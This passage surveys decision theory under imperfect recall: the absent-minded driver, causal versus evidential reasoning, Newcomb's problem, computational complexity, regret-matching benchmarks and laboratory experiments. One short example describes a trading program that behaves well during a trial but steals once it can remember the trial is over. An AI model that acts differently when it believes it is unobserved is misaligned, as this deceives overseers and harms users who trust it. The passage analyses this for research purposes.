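The bets work even if the link between the two choices is imperfect, as long as accepting in the white room raises her probability of accepting in the black room by more than 1/3. She could escape the bets by insisting that her choice in one room is no evidence about her choice in the other. Conitzer finds this unappealing because the rooms are symmetrical, and the example could also stipulate that a brain examination has shown that colour plays no part in her decisions.

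He also shows that memory loss is not necessary. Two women who reason alike and share a bank account could wake in separate rooms, one white and one black, and lose the same 2 from the account.

Even without bookmakers, evidential halving can lead to a worse result than the best plan. Conitzer imagines a coin that lands on heads, tails or its edge with equal probability. Beauty wakes once in one room on heads, once in a second room on tails, and once in each on edge. Left pays 3 on heads or tails, and Right pays 2 at each waking on edge. Always choosing Left averages 2, and always choosing Right averages 4/3. But when Beauty wakes in the first room, she gives heads and edge a probability of 1/2 each. She values Left at ½ · 3 = 1.5 and Right at ½ · 4 = 2, because if she chooses Right here, she expects to choose it in the other room too. She reasons the same way in the second room, so she always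 chooses Right, despite its lower average.

### When choice on the spot agrees with the best plan

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied how far the two successful pairs agree with planning in general. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, which they wrote with two colleagues, builds on that work and defines a test for each pair. The causal thirder's test is action-optimality. An evidential double halver considers changing the probabilities at an information set and supposes that the change applies at every visit to that set but nowhere else. Every planning-optimal strategy passes both tests. Without absentmindedness, the two tests are the same.

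The evidential test avoids the problem of the white and black rooms by stipulating that a choice in one room is no evidence about a choice in the other, because the rooms belong to different information sets. Conitzer had called this solution unappealing in 2015. The stipulation makes good sense for checking a plan one information set at a time, but the resulting theory is narrower than one that treats a choice as evidence about anything it might reveal.

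When an agent has only one information set, the evidential test is more selective than the causal test. In Aumann and colleagues' road with three intersections, the best plan is always to exit (p = 0), but a causal thirder also accepts p = 7/30 and p = 1/2. A double halver who changes p at all three visits together accepts only p = 0, because he compares the values of whole drives.

With several information sets, a bad plan can pass both tests. For example, the player who picks a side twice can pass by choosing left both times, although choosing right both times gives a higher payoff, because each test lets her change only one pick at a time. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply both tests to games with several players, alongside the usual requirement that no player could gain by switching to another whole strategy.

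### When causal reasoning coordinates badly

James Shaw designed a game in 2013 to show that thirders choose badly. Beauty wakes once if the coin lands heads and four times if it lands tails, and she presses Left or Right each time. Always pressing Left averages $250, and always pressing Right gives $200. If Beauty is a causal thirder and is sure that all her other presses match each other, she always presses Right. Shaw took this as evidence for halving.

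Conitzer replies with a game in which halvers and thirders cannot disagree. Beauty wakes exactly three times, with no coin toss, and presses Left or Right each time. Her total payoff depends on how often she presses Right:

| Times she presses Right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | $200 | $300 | $0 | $100 |

Suppose again that she is sure her other two presses match. Pressing Right now raises her payoff by $100, from $200 to $300 if both are Left and from $0 to $100 if both are Right. A causal reasoner therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have given her $200. An evidential reasoner expects all three presses to match, so she presses Left.

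Everyone would give each day a probability of 1/3, so her beliefs about which day it is don't explain her poor result. Conitzer strengthens the point by adding a coin that has a 1% chance of replacing the game with one that pays $100 for each Left. A causal reasoner with the correct odds still presses Right. If she got the odds backwards, she would press Left and do much better. A higher payoff therefore doesn't show that the beliefs behind it were correct.

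This counts against causal reasoning when Beauty can't randomize, but less clearly when she can. Her best plan is then to press Right with a probability of about 0.15, which averages about $221. Causal reasoning supports this plan once she has adopted it, because Left and Right are then equally good at each waking. But it also supports always pressing Right once she has adopted that plan, because a single switch to Left would reduce her payoff from $100 to nothing. As in the three-intersection example, a causal reasoner needs a way to choose the better plan before she starts.

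### Newcomb's problem and the predictor's simulation

The driver's choices are linked because he makes both of them. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a prediction links an agent's choice to the contents of a box. The agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the closed box or take both. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted she would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the million is in it. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because her choice can't change what is in them.

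Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, develop a suggestion that would reconcile a causal reasoner with taking one box. The predictor may have made its prediction by simulating her, and she may be unable to tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the closed box, which is worth $1,000,000. If she is the real agent, it costs her $1,000. With a probability of 1/2 for each, taking one box is better by

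0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Any probability above 1 in 1,001 of being the simulation would be enough to favor taking only the opaque box. Newcomb's problem now resembles the absent-minded driver problem, because the agent has two decision points that it cannot tell apart.

With a less reliable predictor, the probability she gives to being the simulation depends on whether she is a thirder or a halver. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor that is right 75% of the time with a fair coin. On heads the predictor fills the closed box at random, and on tails it simulates her and acts on the result. She makes one choice on heads and two on tails, as Beauty does, so she gives being the simulation a probability of 1/3 as a thirder and 1/4 as a halver. With a million dollars at stake, she takes one box in either case.

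If the prize were only $2,500, a causal thirder and a causal halver would disagree. The expected payoff, calculated in advance, would be $1,875 for taking one box and $1,625 for taking both. A causal thirder would take one box, because they would value it at (1/3)($2,500) − (2/3)($1,000), or about $167, more than taking both. A causal halver would take both, because they would calculate the same difference as (1/4)($2,500) − (3/4)($1,000), or −$125.

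Other people's behaviour may depend on the agent's in more complicated ways. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time. If Dorothea stays silent with probability p, she expects Theodora to stay silent each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would have the same probability of staying silent if, on each occasion, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6.

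Dorothea can therefore regard herself as one of seven equally likely decision makers, the six simulations and the real Dorothea. Her best plan is to stay silent with probability about 0.88, and she would approve it if she used causal reasoning with thirding. But she would also approve always testifying, which is worse, and p = 0.36, the worst plan available to her.

An exact model of this kind exists only if the dependence equals some polynomial in p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients, as Theodora's does. Cooper and colleagues can approximate any continuous dependence with a growing number of simulations. If the dependence is differentiable, they can also replace the simulations with a weight for each party that measures how strongly its behaviour responds to the agent's. The best plan then always passes the causal test.

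These beliefs have less independent support than thirding has for the driver. He visits two intersections, and a thirder's belief matches how often he is at each, but a predictor who studies someone's genes may not simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might still identify with anything that is certain to act as she does, whether or not it shares her experiences. Even then, there is no single probability that she is a simulation, because one can always add a simulation whose result the predictor ignores. Adding it changes the probability but not the recommended choice. Cooper and colleagues openly say that they are looking for beliefs that would justify a good policy.

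They also prove that the approach has limits. Suppose the predictor fills the box if the agent is certain to take one box, and leaves it empty if there is any chance that she will take both. The probability that the box is full then jumps from 0 to 1 when her probability of taking one box reaches exactly 1, and no fixed number of simulated choices can reproduce that jump.

Cooper and colleagues show that when dependence can be discontinuous, there is a problem whose only best plan fails the causal test under any reasonable theory of where the agent is. They call a theory reasonable if the agent gives some probability to being an exact copy of herself when there may be one, treats her act as making the copy's act more likely, and gives no probability to situations that never arise. The approach also assumes that everyone whose behaviour depends on hers randomizes independently at each decision,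 as the driver does with his coin, and they show that they cannot drop this assumption either.

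## How hard it is to find the best plan

All sides of the dispute assume that the driver can work out his best plan in the bar. This takes only a little algebra when there are two intersections, but nobody knows a fast way to do it for problems with many information sets and actions. Computer scientists have therefore taken an interest in the test that Aumann and colleagues apply at the intersection, which a computer can carry out quickly even when it cannot find the best plan.

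### From trees to polynomials and back

The driver's expected payoff, 4p − 3p², is a polynomial, as it is in any finite decision problem. The probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the expected payoff is the sum of these products, each multiplied by the outcome's payoff. An information set with two actions contributes one variable. If a path enters the set twice, that variable can appear squared, as p does here.

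One can also start from a polynomial and build a decision problem for it, as Gimbert and colleagues show. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, illustrate the construction with 2x²y − 3xyz, where x, y and z lie between 0 and 1. A chance move picks one of the two terms with equal probability. The agent then makes one choice for each variable in the term, and a squared variable counts as two:

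| Term | Choices, in order | Payoff for going left every time | Contribution to the expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x²y | x, x, y | 4 | ½ · 4 · x²y |
| −3xyz | x, y, z | −6 | ½ · (−6) · xyz |

Going right at any point ends the problem with a payoff of 0. All the choices marked x lie in one information set, where the agent goes left with probability x. The same holds for y and z. Her best plan is to go left at x and y and right at z, which is worth 2.

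Different trees can have the same polynomial. For 4p − 3p², the construction gives a problem in which chance decides, with equal probability, whether the driver makes one choice or two. The payoff is 8 for continuing when he has one choice, and −6 for continuing both times when he has two. The tree differs from that of the original highway problem, but every p has the same expected payoff in both, so the best plan is still p = 2/3.

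### Why the best plan can be out of reach

Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992 that finding the best plan under imperfect recall is *NP-hard*. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast solution method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for one NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for thousands of others.

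*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* gives a short proof based on a standard puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition involves three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

The puzzle becomes a decision problem if chance picks one of the conditions and the agent then sets that condition's three variables one after another. She gets 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. She knows which variable she is setting but not which condition chance picked, so she must treat A the same way wherever it appears. Some plan is worth 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could find the best plan could solve the puzzle. No variable comes up twice on the same path, so the problem is hard even without absentmindedness.

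The problem stays hard even if an approximate answer is enough. If the agent tosses a fair coin for each variable, she satisfies any given condition with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight ways to set its three variables violates it. A theorem of Johan Håstad implies that it is NP-hard to tell problems with a perfect plan from problems in which no plan is worth noticeably more than 7/8. So even when a perfect plan exists, it is hard to find a plan that clearly beats coin tossing.

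With absentmindedness, finding the best plan can be hard even with a single information set, if it offers many actions. Suppose an agent twice names a person from a list, never knowing whether she has already named one, and gets 1 if she names two different people who know each other and 0 otherwise. By a 1965 theorem of Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus, her best plan is to pick at random from the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else. If the group has k members, she gets 1 − 1/k on average. Finding the largest such group is NP-hard.

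The driver avoids this difficulty because he has only two actions. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes a method that stays fast when the total number of actions is fixed, however often the agent returns to the same information set. Adding intersections to the highway would therefore not make his problem hard in this sense. An agent with A-loss recall, who forgets only her own actions, can also find her best plan quickly. She doesn't need to randomize, so she can infer what she did from her plan.

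Absentmindedness also makes exact answers harder to state. Suppose a driver faces three intersections and gets 1 at the second or third exit and 0 anywhere else. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is p − p³. This is highest at p = 1/√3, or about 0.577, which can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers. Gimbert and colleagues show that deciding whether an absentminded agent can reach a given payoff is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Computer scientists believe this problem is harder than the version without absentmindedness, which is NP-complete.

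### Why action-optimal plans are first-order optima

Since the best plan may be too hard to compute, practical methods usually look for a *first-order optimum*, a plan where no small change brings a gain proportional to the size of the change. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that these plans are exactly the action-optimal ones.

The driver's case shows why. Let x be his probability of continuing and y his probability of exiting, and treat them for the moment as separate variables. His expected payoff is 4xy for getting home plus x² for the motel. If x rises by a small amount δ, the first part grows by 4yδ and the second by

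2xδ + δ².

The 2xδ term comes from continuing slightly more often at one intersection or the other. The δ² term comes from doing so at both on the same drive, and it becomes negligible as δ shrinks. To a first approximation, the effect of changing the rule at both intersections is therefore the sum of the effects of changing it at each one separately.

The slope of the payoff is 4y + 2x for continuing and 4x for exiting. A causal thirder on the road values each action at its slope divided by the average number of visits.

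The two probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. A small shift helps, to first order, only if it moves probability to the action with the higher slope. A plan is therefore a first-order optimum if every action it uses has the highest slope at its information set. Dividing all the slopes at an information set by the same number of visits doesn't change which is highest, so the condition for action-optimality is the same.

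A first-order optimum can still be a very bad plan. In the version from *Imperfect-Recall Games* where only the third exit has a positive payoff, the slope of the driver's expected payoff is zero at p = 0, so always exiting is action-optimal. If he continued once, he would only reach the second exit and leave there with a payoff of 0. Always exiting also gives him 0, the lowest possible payoff, while the best plan would give him 8/9. An evidential reasoner would reject always exiting.

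### What a check at the intersection can establish

A computer can find all the slopes by going through the tree once in each direction. To check a plan for action-optimality, it then only has to compare the slopes at each information set. The evidential test is harder because it compares the plan with every other choice of probabilities at each information set, and nobody knows a fast way to do this in general.

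Finding an action-optimal plan is also feasible if a small error is allowed. The running time grows as a power of 1/ε, where the error ε is the largest gain, judged in advance and by the causal calculation, still available from changing the plan at one information set. This is fast for an error of one in a thousand but not for an error in the hundredth decimal place. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* gives evidence that no method is fast at that precision. It also shows that, for plans that pass the evidential test, there is probably no fast method even for moderate accuracy.

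The paper raises the question of whether this difference supports causal thirding as a standard for some purposes. The difference is a good practical reason to search for plans that pass the causal test, but a plan that passes isn't necessarily good enough. Deciding whether any action-optimal plan reaches a given payoff is again NP-hard, because the best plan is action-optimal, so the question is equivalent to asking whether any plan reaches that payoff. Aumann and colleagues told their driver with three acceptable plans to pick the best one before setting out. In a large problem, making that choice can be the hard part, and checking the plan during the drive can't replace it.

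### Regret matching and the 2026 benchmark

*Gradient descent* is the usual way to find a first-order optimum. To maximize a payoff, it repeatedly shifts the probabilities in proportion to the slopes, then moves them back into the permitted range if necessary. The user chooses the step size.

*Regret matching*, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, needs no step size. Programmers had used it mainly for two-player games such as poker. At each information set, the algorithm keeps a running total for every action. In each round, it adds to that total the action's slope minus the average slope under the current probabilities. This difference is the agent's "regret" for not using the action more. In the next round, each action's probability is proportional to its total, with negative totals counted as zero.

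A variant called regret matching⁺ also resets negative totals to zero after every round. Starting from a fair coin, it finds the driver's plan in a few rounds:

| Round | Continue probability p | Slope for continuing | Slope for exiting | New total for continuing | New total for exiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 2.74 | 1.44 |
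| 4 | 0.656 | 2.69 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.664 | | | | |

The algorithm overshoots in the second and third rounds, but the totals grow and later corrections become smaller.

Tewolde and colleagues tested regret matching on 61 problems from three families, with trees of between 86 and about 23 million points. In the first family, an agent may go through several tests before a real task and cannot tell the tests from the task. In the second, which resembles the game Battleship, an agent searches for hidden groups and remembers her hits but forgets her misses. The third consists of randomly generated trees.

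Tewolde and colleagues also ran Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan if it finishes. It finished on 17 of the 61 problems within the time limit, which was usually four hours. The other methods look only for a first-order optimum. The researchers started each of these methods from 12 random plans and reported the median result.

| Method | Matched the best value any method found | Finished within the limits |
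|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 36.1% | 27.9% |
| Gradient descent | 44.3% | 72.1% |
| AMSGrad (gradient method with adaptive steps) | 60.7% | 98.4% |
| Regret matching | 70.5% | 83.6% |
| Regret matching⁺ | 70.5% | 90.2% |

If anything, the comparison favoured the gradient methods. Tewolde and colleagues tried four step sizes for gradient descent and 27 settings for AMSGrad and kept the fastest, while regret matching had nothing to tune.

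The percentages only compare the methods with each other. The true optimum is unknown for most of the problems. In the testing and search problems that the exact solver finished, regret matching found the same value much faster. It did worse on random trees. On three of these, with about 24,000, 35,000 and 42,000 points, the solver found plans worth 0.72, 1.00 and 0.69 before running out of time, while regret matching typically stopped at 0.66, 0.92 and 0.65. On a testing problem with 540,000 points, the solver didn't finish and reached only 6.41, while regret matching found a plan worth 8.54 in 19 seconds.

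Tewolde and colleagues also construct problems on which these local methods do arbitrarily badly. In one, the expected payoff is

(pᵏ − ε)²/ε.

With ε = 0.01 and k = 100, the payoff is about 98 at p = 1 and 0.01 at p = 0. But the payoff falls as p rises from 0 to about 0.955, and only then starts to increase. A method that starts from a random p therefore has about a 95% chance of ending up at p = 0. Adjusting ε and k can make the failure as large and as likely as one wants.

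Regret matching can also fail where gradient descent succeeds. Suppose an agent wins 16 if she goes left twice and then right twice, but never knows how many moves she has made. If she goes left with probability x, her expected payoff is 16x²(1 − x)², which peaks at 1 when x = 1/2. Unless regret matching starts at exactly x = 1/2, its first step takes it to always left or always right. Both plans win nothing, and changing any single move still wins nothing, so all the slopes are zero and the algorithm stays there. Gradient descent finds the best plan if it starts close enough to it. In another constructed case, regret matching's large first step takes it to the best plan, while gradient descent can get stuck at a plan worth one ninth as much.

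The benchmark did not include a proof that regret matching would reach even a first-order optimum. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) prove this for regret matching⁺ in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*. With suitable starting totals, the number of rounds it needs to reach an error of ε grows at most in proportion to 1/ε⁴, so halving the error multiplies this bound by 16. The original version can take exponentially many rounds, even in a game where two players share the same payoff. Such slow cases may be uncommon, since the two versions did about equally well on the 61 problems.

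### Proving that no better plan exists

Regret matching produces a plan but gives no indication of how much better another plan might be. Zheng and colleagues approach the problem from the other side, by proving upper limits on what any plan can achieve. For the driver, such a proof takes one line:

4/3 − (4p − 3p²) = 3(p − 2/3)².

A square is never negative, so no plan is worth more than 4/3, and only p = 2/3 is worth that much. The same idea works for Aumann and colleagues' three-intersection example. Subtracting the expected payoff from 7 leaves

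p · (20(p − 0.55)² + 0.95),

which is never negative for p between 0 and 1. This proves that always exiting is the best plan, which the test for action-optimality could not do.

In general, the method is to find the smallest number t for which t minus the expected payoff can be written as a sum of squares, some of them multiplied by quantities that cannot be negative, such as p. For squares up to a given degree, a computer can find t by solving a *semidefinite program*, a type of optimization problem with good algorithms. Allowing higher degrees lowers t towards the payoff of the best plan. Zheng and colleagues show that for almost all problems, t reaches that payoff at some finite degree. Without absentmindedness, this degree depends on the number of information sets. For problems like the driver's, where sums of squares can also be used to prove that the payoff curve always bends downward,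 the program with the lowest degree is enough to find the best payoff.

The method cannot avoid NP-hardness, because the programs grow quickly. With 20 variables, the main matrix has 231 rows when the squares have degree at most 4 and 10,626 rows when they have degree at most 8.

### When several players forget

*Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that, under the usual assumptions, deciding whether a game with several forgetful players has an equilibrium in behavioral strategies is harder than finding the best plan for one player, even for approximate equilibria. Checking that a single player's plan reaches a target payoff is easy, but checking an equilibrium also requires confirming that no player has a better plan, which is NP-hard.

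The proof combines the forgetful penalty kick, which has no equilibrium, with a second game, so that the players avoid the kick only if one of them cannot reach a certain payoff in the second game. Determining whether the combined game has an equilibrium would therefore also determine whether that player can reach that payoff.

Zheng and colleagues extend their method to such games, where it either finds an equilibrium or proves that there is none. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies games between two opponents who always know how many moves have been made, which rules out absentmindedness. It converts each game into an equivalent one with perfect recall, to which the standard algorithms apply. The new game can be exponentially larger, depending on how much the players can forget, and the conversion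 assumes that they can use mixed strategies. The paper also proves that finding the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff is probably harder with behavioral strategies than with mixed ones. A shared coin can therefore make a team's best strategy easier to compute as well as more valuable.

### What recall is worth

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, define the *value of recall* as an agent's best payoff with perfect recall divided by her best payoff without it. An agent with perfect recall remembers everything she once knew, but she still doesn't know what she never observed. The driver would get 4 instead of 4/3, so his value of recall is 3.

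A lone agent can gain from recall only if she is absentminded or chance plays a part. Otherwise she can pick the outcome she likes best and fix the action at each information set on the way there. For games with absentmindedness but no chance, Berker and colleagues derive a limit on the gain from how many times each action is taken on the path to an outcome. The absent-minded driver gets home by continuing once and then exiting, both at the same information set. If he chooses each action with probability 1/2, he gets home a quarter of the time, so recall can multiply his best expected payoff by at most 4, as long as no payoff is negative. The factor is exactly 4 if getting home is the only outcome with a positive payoff.

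If only the 17th exit has a payoff, a driver with perfect recall can get about 45 times the expected payoff of a driver who can't tell the exits apart. If an agent must go left ten times and then right ten times, recall multiplies the best expected payoff by 2²⁰, or more than a million.

When a problem involves chance, recall can be valuable even if the agent is not absentminded. Suppose an agent sees one of n equally likely symbols and must name it twice, but forgets it before the second time. She succeeds with probability 1/n, while an agent with recall always succeeds, so recall multiplies the probability of success by n.

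Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, ask how large a factor recall could add to the expected payoff of an agent who is not absentminded, if payoffs can be any nonnegative numbers. The answer depends on which outcomes conflict, meaning that they require different actions at the same information set. Suppose chance decides which of five equally likely prizes of equal value is available, and the prizes form a ring in which each conflicts with its two neighbours. With recall, the agent can win whichever prize is available. Without it, any plan works for at most two of the five, so recall multiplies her expected payoff by 5/2. Under the usual assumptions, computing the largest possible factor is even harder than finding the best plan.

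An agent with no opponents can always ignore what she remembers, so recall never lowers her best payoff. But it can make more bad plans action-optimal. Recall gives her new information sets, and if she expects to act badly at one, she may never go there.

In games, recall can leave everyone worse off. The 2024 paper describes an investor who may try out a trading program, first in a free trial and then with real money. If the program cannot tell which stage it is in, it has reason to behave well in both, because if it tries to steal, it will probably be caught during the trial. The investor therefore trusts it, and both gain. If the program can remember that the trial is over, it will behave well during the trial and then steal the money. The investor foresees this and does not use the program.

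## Experiments with people who cannot tell the intersections apart

The arguments so far are about what an absent-minded driver should do. Economists have also tried to find out what people do in his position, which is difficult because people in a laboratory remember the choice they made a minute ago. To get around this, experimenters have given the two intersections to two different people, overloaded participants' memory, or let chance decide which intersection a choice applies to.

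In all three designs, a choice made on the road applies to only one intersection, as Aumann and colleagues assume. Unlike Piccione and Rubinstein's driver, participants cannot change their strategy for the rest of the drive.

### One driver played by two people

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that the standard methods of experimental economics cannot make people absentminded. They instead tested Gilboa's two-agent game, in which one participant decided at the first exit, a partner decided at the second, and both received the same payoff. Neither knew which role they had or whether the other had already chosen.

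When Huck and Müller kept pairing people with new partners at random, the participants' behaviour strongly supported Gilboa's equilibrium, in which both continue with the planning-optimal probability. *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab* (Deck and Sarangi, 2006) reports that when the same two people played together repeatedly, they settled into different roles, one continuing and the other exiting. The driver can't split the roles this way, so only the version with changing partners resembles his problem.

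Deck and Sarangi also point out that sharing the payoff may change how participants behave. A participant who exits takes a risk with someone else's money and may leave that person with no decision to make. If people dislike doing either, they will exit less often than they would if driving alone. Huck and Müller also didn't ask anyone for a plan, so their results cannot show whether people depart from one.

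### Making people forget

Deck and Sarangi tried to induce real absentmindedness by dividing people's attention. They recruited 54 students in busy places at the University of Arkansas, such as the student union, and had them use handheld devices. In each of 30 rounds, participants had five seconds to look at a highway map and choose to exit or continue. In the same five seconds, they could also earn 10 cents by matching a letter.

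Each map showed payoffs between $1 and $5 for the first exit, the second exit and the end of the road. Each of the 15 maps appeared twice, but never in consecutive rounds. The choice a participant made the first time a map appeared applied to the first exit, and the choice made the second time applied to the second exit. The map appeared again even if the participant had already exited, but the second choice then had no effect.

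Afterwards, participants looked at 16 maps and said which ones they had seen. Deck and Sarangi left the maps from the first and last rounds out of the analysis, because people tend to remember those best. On the remaining 14, participants gave 7.53 correct answers on average, compared with 7 expected from guessing. They recognized 63% of the maps they had seen but also claimed to have seen 55% of the new ones. Their memory was poor, though perhaps slightly better than chance.

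The table gives the results for four maps on which the second exit paid the most. The first map has the driver's original payoffs with $1 added to each, which does not change the best plan.

| Payoffs (first exit, second exit, end) | Best continue probability | First exit expected under the best plan | Took the first exit | Took the second exit | Reached the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 2 | 2/3 | 33% | 65% | 14% | 22% |
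| 2, 5, 3 | 3/4 | 25% | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| 1, 4, 3 | 1 | 0% | 37% | 20% | 43% |
| 2, 5, 4 | 1 | 0% | 64% | 18% | 18% |

On the first map, participants continued only about 35% of the time, less than Piccione and Rubinstein's time-consistent probability of 4/9. Nearly two-thirds of them received the lowest payoff. Deck and Sarangi take this as evidence that people are subject to the paradox.

The last two rows make this less convincing. On these maps, the driver should always continue, whether he reasons like Piccione and Rubinstein or like Aumann and colleagues. The two maps' payoffs differ by only $1 at each destination, yet the share of participants who took the first exit rose from 37% to 64%, which surprised Deck and Sarangi. If people exit this often when neither calculation favours it, some of the exits on the first two maps probably had nothing to do with the paradox.

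At the end of the experiment, participants made a plan for four of the maps. They imagined programming a car either to exit or to continue, with the same instruction applying at both exits. On the map with payoffs 1, 5 and 2, 54% planned to continue but had earlier taken the first exit when choosing on the road. Only 24% had ended up where their plan would have taken them.

Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, object that this compares different kinds of strategies, because participants could vary their choices on the road but had to plan a pure strategy. Someone who always followed the best plan, continuing with probability 2/3, would reach the end on only 4/9 of drives. On the other 5/9, they would seem to have abandoned a plan to continue, even though they had not changed their mind. Deck and Sarangi later published their method as *Inducing imperfect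 recall in the lab* (2009).

### Comparing plans with choices on the road

Levati and colleagues let participants randomize both when planning and on the road. The 144 participants, all students in Jena, chose how many of the 100 balls in an imaginary urn to mark "exit", and the rest were marked "continue". A computer then drew a ball and put it back before any further draw.

In the planning stage, participants filled one urn for each of 56 maps, and the computer used that urn at both intersections. The maps combined 14 sets of payoffs with four background colours, which made individual maps harder to remember. On the road, each map appeared twice, and participants filled a separate urn each time. They made 144 choices, including some on filler maps, and had no time limit.

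For half of the participants, the first appearance of a map always stood for the first intersection. These participants could use timing as a clue, because a map that appeared late in the session was more likely to be a repeat. To some extent they did, continuing more often early on and exiting more often later.

For the other half, the computer decided at random which of the two choices applied to which intersection, so even a participant with a perfect memory could not know which intersection a choice was for. A participant who recognized a map could still benefit by filling one urn entirely with "continue" and the other entirely with "exit". With payoffs of 0, 40 and 10, this would average 20, compared with 13.3 for the best single urn. Levati and colleagues therefore kept the long series of maps in this version too.

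Half of the participants in each version also guessed which intersection they were at and bet on the guess. The safest bet had the highest average payoff for anyone less than two-thirds sure of their guess. Participants chose it 85% of the time when the maps came in their natural order and 81% of the time when the order was random, so they seem to have felt about equally uncertain in both cases. Levati and colleagues estimate that participants truly recalled a map about 2–3% of the time.

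Ten sets of payoffs had the highest payoff at the second exit and a best plan that involved randomizing. On all ten, participants in every group continued less often on the road than they had planned. With four groups, this makes 40 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant at the 10% level in 37 of them. The continue probability on the road averaged 69% of the planned one in the natural order and 85% in the random order. These are some of the results for the groups that did not make guesses:

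| Payoffs (first exit, second exit, end) | Best plan | Time-consistent rule | Natural order: plan | Natural order: road | Random order: plan | Random order: road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 40, 10 | 67% | 44% | 77% | 53% | 80% | 76% |
| 30, 90, 40 | 60% | 40% | 61% | 44% | 61% | 51% |
| 30, 70, 30 | 50% | 33% | 54% | 36% | 53% | 43% |
| 30, 50, 10 | 25% | 17% | 45% | 31% | 41% | 30% |

The first row is the original problem with the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten. In the natural order, the average continue probability fell from 77% in the plan to 53% in the choice. In the random order, which gave participants no clue about their location, it fell only from 80% to 76%, which could easily be due to chance.

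For all these payoffs, Piccione and Rubinstein's time-consistent rule is to continue with two-thirds of the best plan's probability. The average of 69% in the natural order is close to this ratio, but participants do not seem to have followed the rule. In the natural-order group that made guesses, the average for the first set of payoffs was 44%, almost exactly the rule's 4/9. But these participants continued with a probability of about 84% when they guessed they were at the first intersection and about 32% when they guessed the second.

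The same thing happened, to a lesser degree, when the order was random and participants could guess no better than chance. With the same payoffs, they continued with a probability of 75% if they guessed the first intersection and 59% if they guessed the second. Levati and colleagues conclude that people sometimes behave as if they knew where they were.

Another set of payoffs supports this explanation. With payoffs of 50, 10 and 30, the driver should always exit. The average probability of continuing was 2% in participants' plans but rose to 23% on the road. The increase makes sense if some participants acted as though they were at the second intersection, where continuing pays 30 and exiting pays 10.

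Everyone made plans first, so the order of the two stages may also have contributed to the difference between plans and choices. In the random-order group without guesses, the continue probability fell by about 12 percentage points over the road stage. The passage of time gave these participants no information about their location, so they may have been tired or may have changed how they approached the task. This drift matters because it exceeds their average difference between plan and choice, which was only about 9 points.

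### Whether the change was a mistake

Levati and colleagues regard their results as support for Piccione and Rubinstein's prediction that drivers on the road will want to exit more often than they planned. The results show that people often fail to carry out their plans, but they are also compatible with Aumann and colleagues' method of calculation. Under that method, a participant who expects to follow the best plan at the other intersection loses nothing by exiting more often at this one.

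Many participants' own plans even gave them a reason to exit. With payoffs of 0, 40 and 10, for example, the average plan was to continue with a probability of nearly 80%, while the best probability is 67%. A participant who expected to follow such a plan at the other intersection would have had a good reason to exit at this one, unless the same reasoning would have led them to exit at both.

For the three sets of payoffs whose best continue probability was below 40%, the average choice on the road was closer to that probability than the average plan was, in all four groups. With payoffs of 30, 50 and 10, a driver who sets out with the average planned probability of 45% for both intersections expects 30.9. If he sets out with the average of 31% chosen on the road, he expects 32.4, almost the maximum of 32.5.

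We can't determine whether a driver should abandon a plan by observing that drivers tend to. Even if every participant had kept to the plan, Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation for a driver already on the road could still be right.

The experiments also cannot settle the dispute between thirding and halving. Each map appeared a second time regardless of what the participant chose, whereas the driver reaches the second intersection only if he continues at the first. Thirding and halving therefore both give a probability of 1/2 that the participant is seeing the map for the first time.

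### A later adaptation

No later experiment seems to have tested the driver's problem itself. Salaghe, Papadovasilaki and colleagues adapted it in *Temptation and Retirement Accounts* (2020) as an investment game with 27 participants. The participants first planned whether to choose a safe asset that paid 1 or a risky asset that was equally likely to pay 0 or 4. They then watched exit signs flash past too quickly to count and chose again. A coin toss determined whether they had reached the bad exit or the good one. Sixteen participants chose the safe asset both times, and eight planned to choose it but switched to the risky one.

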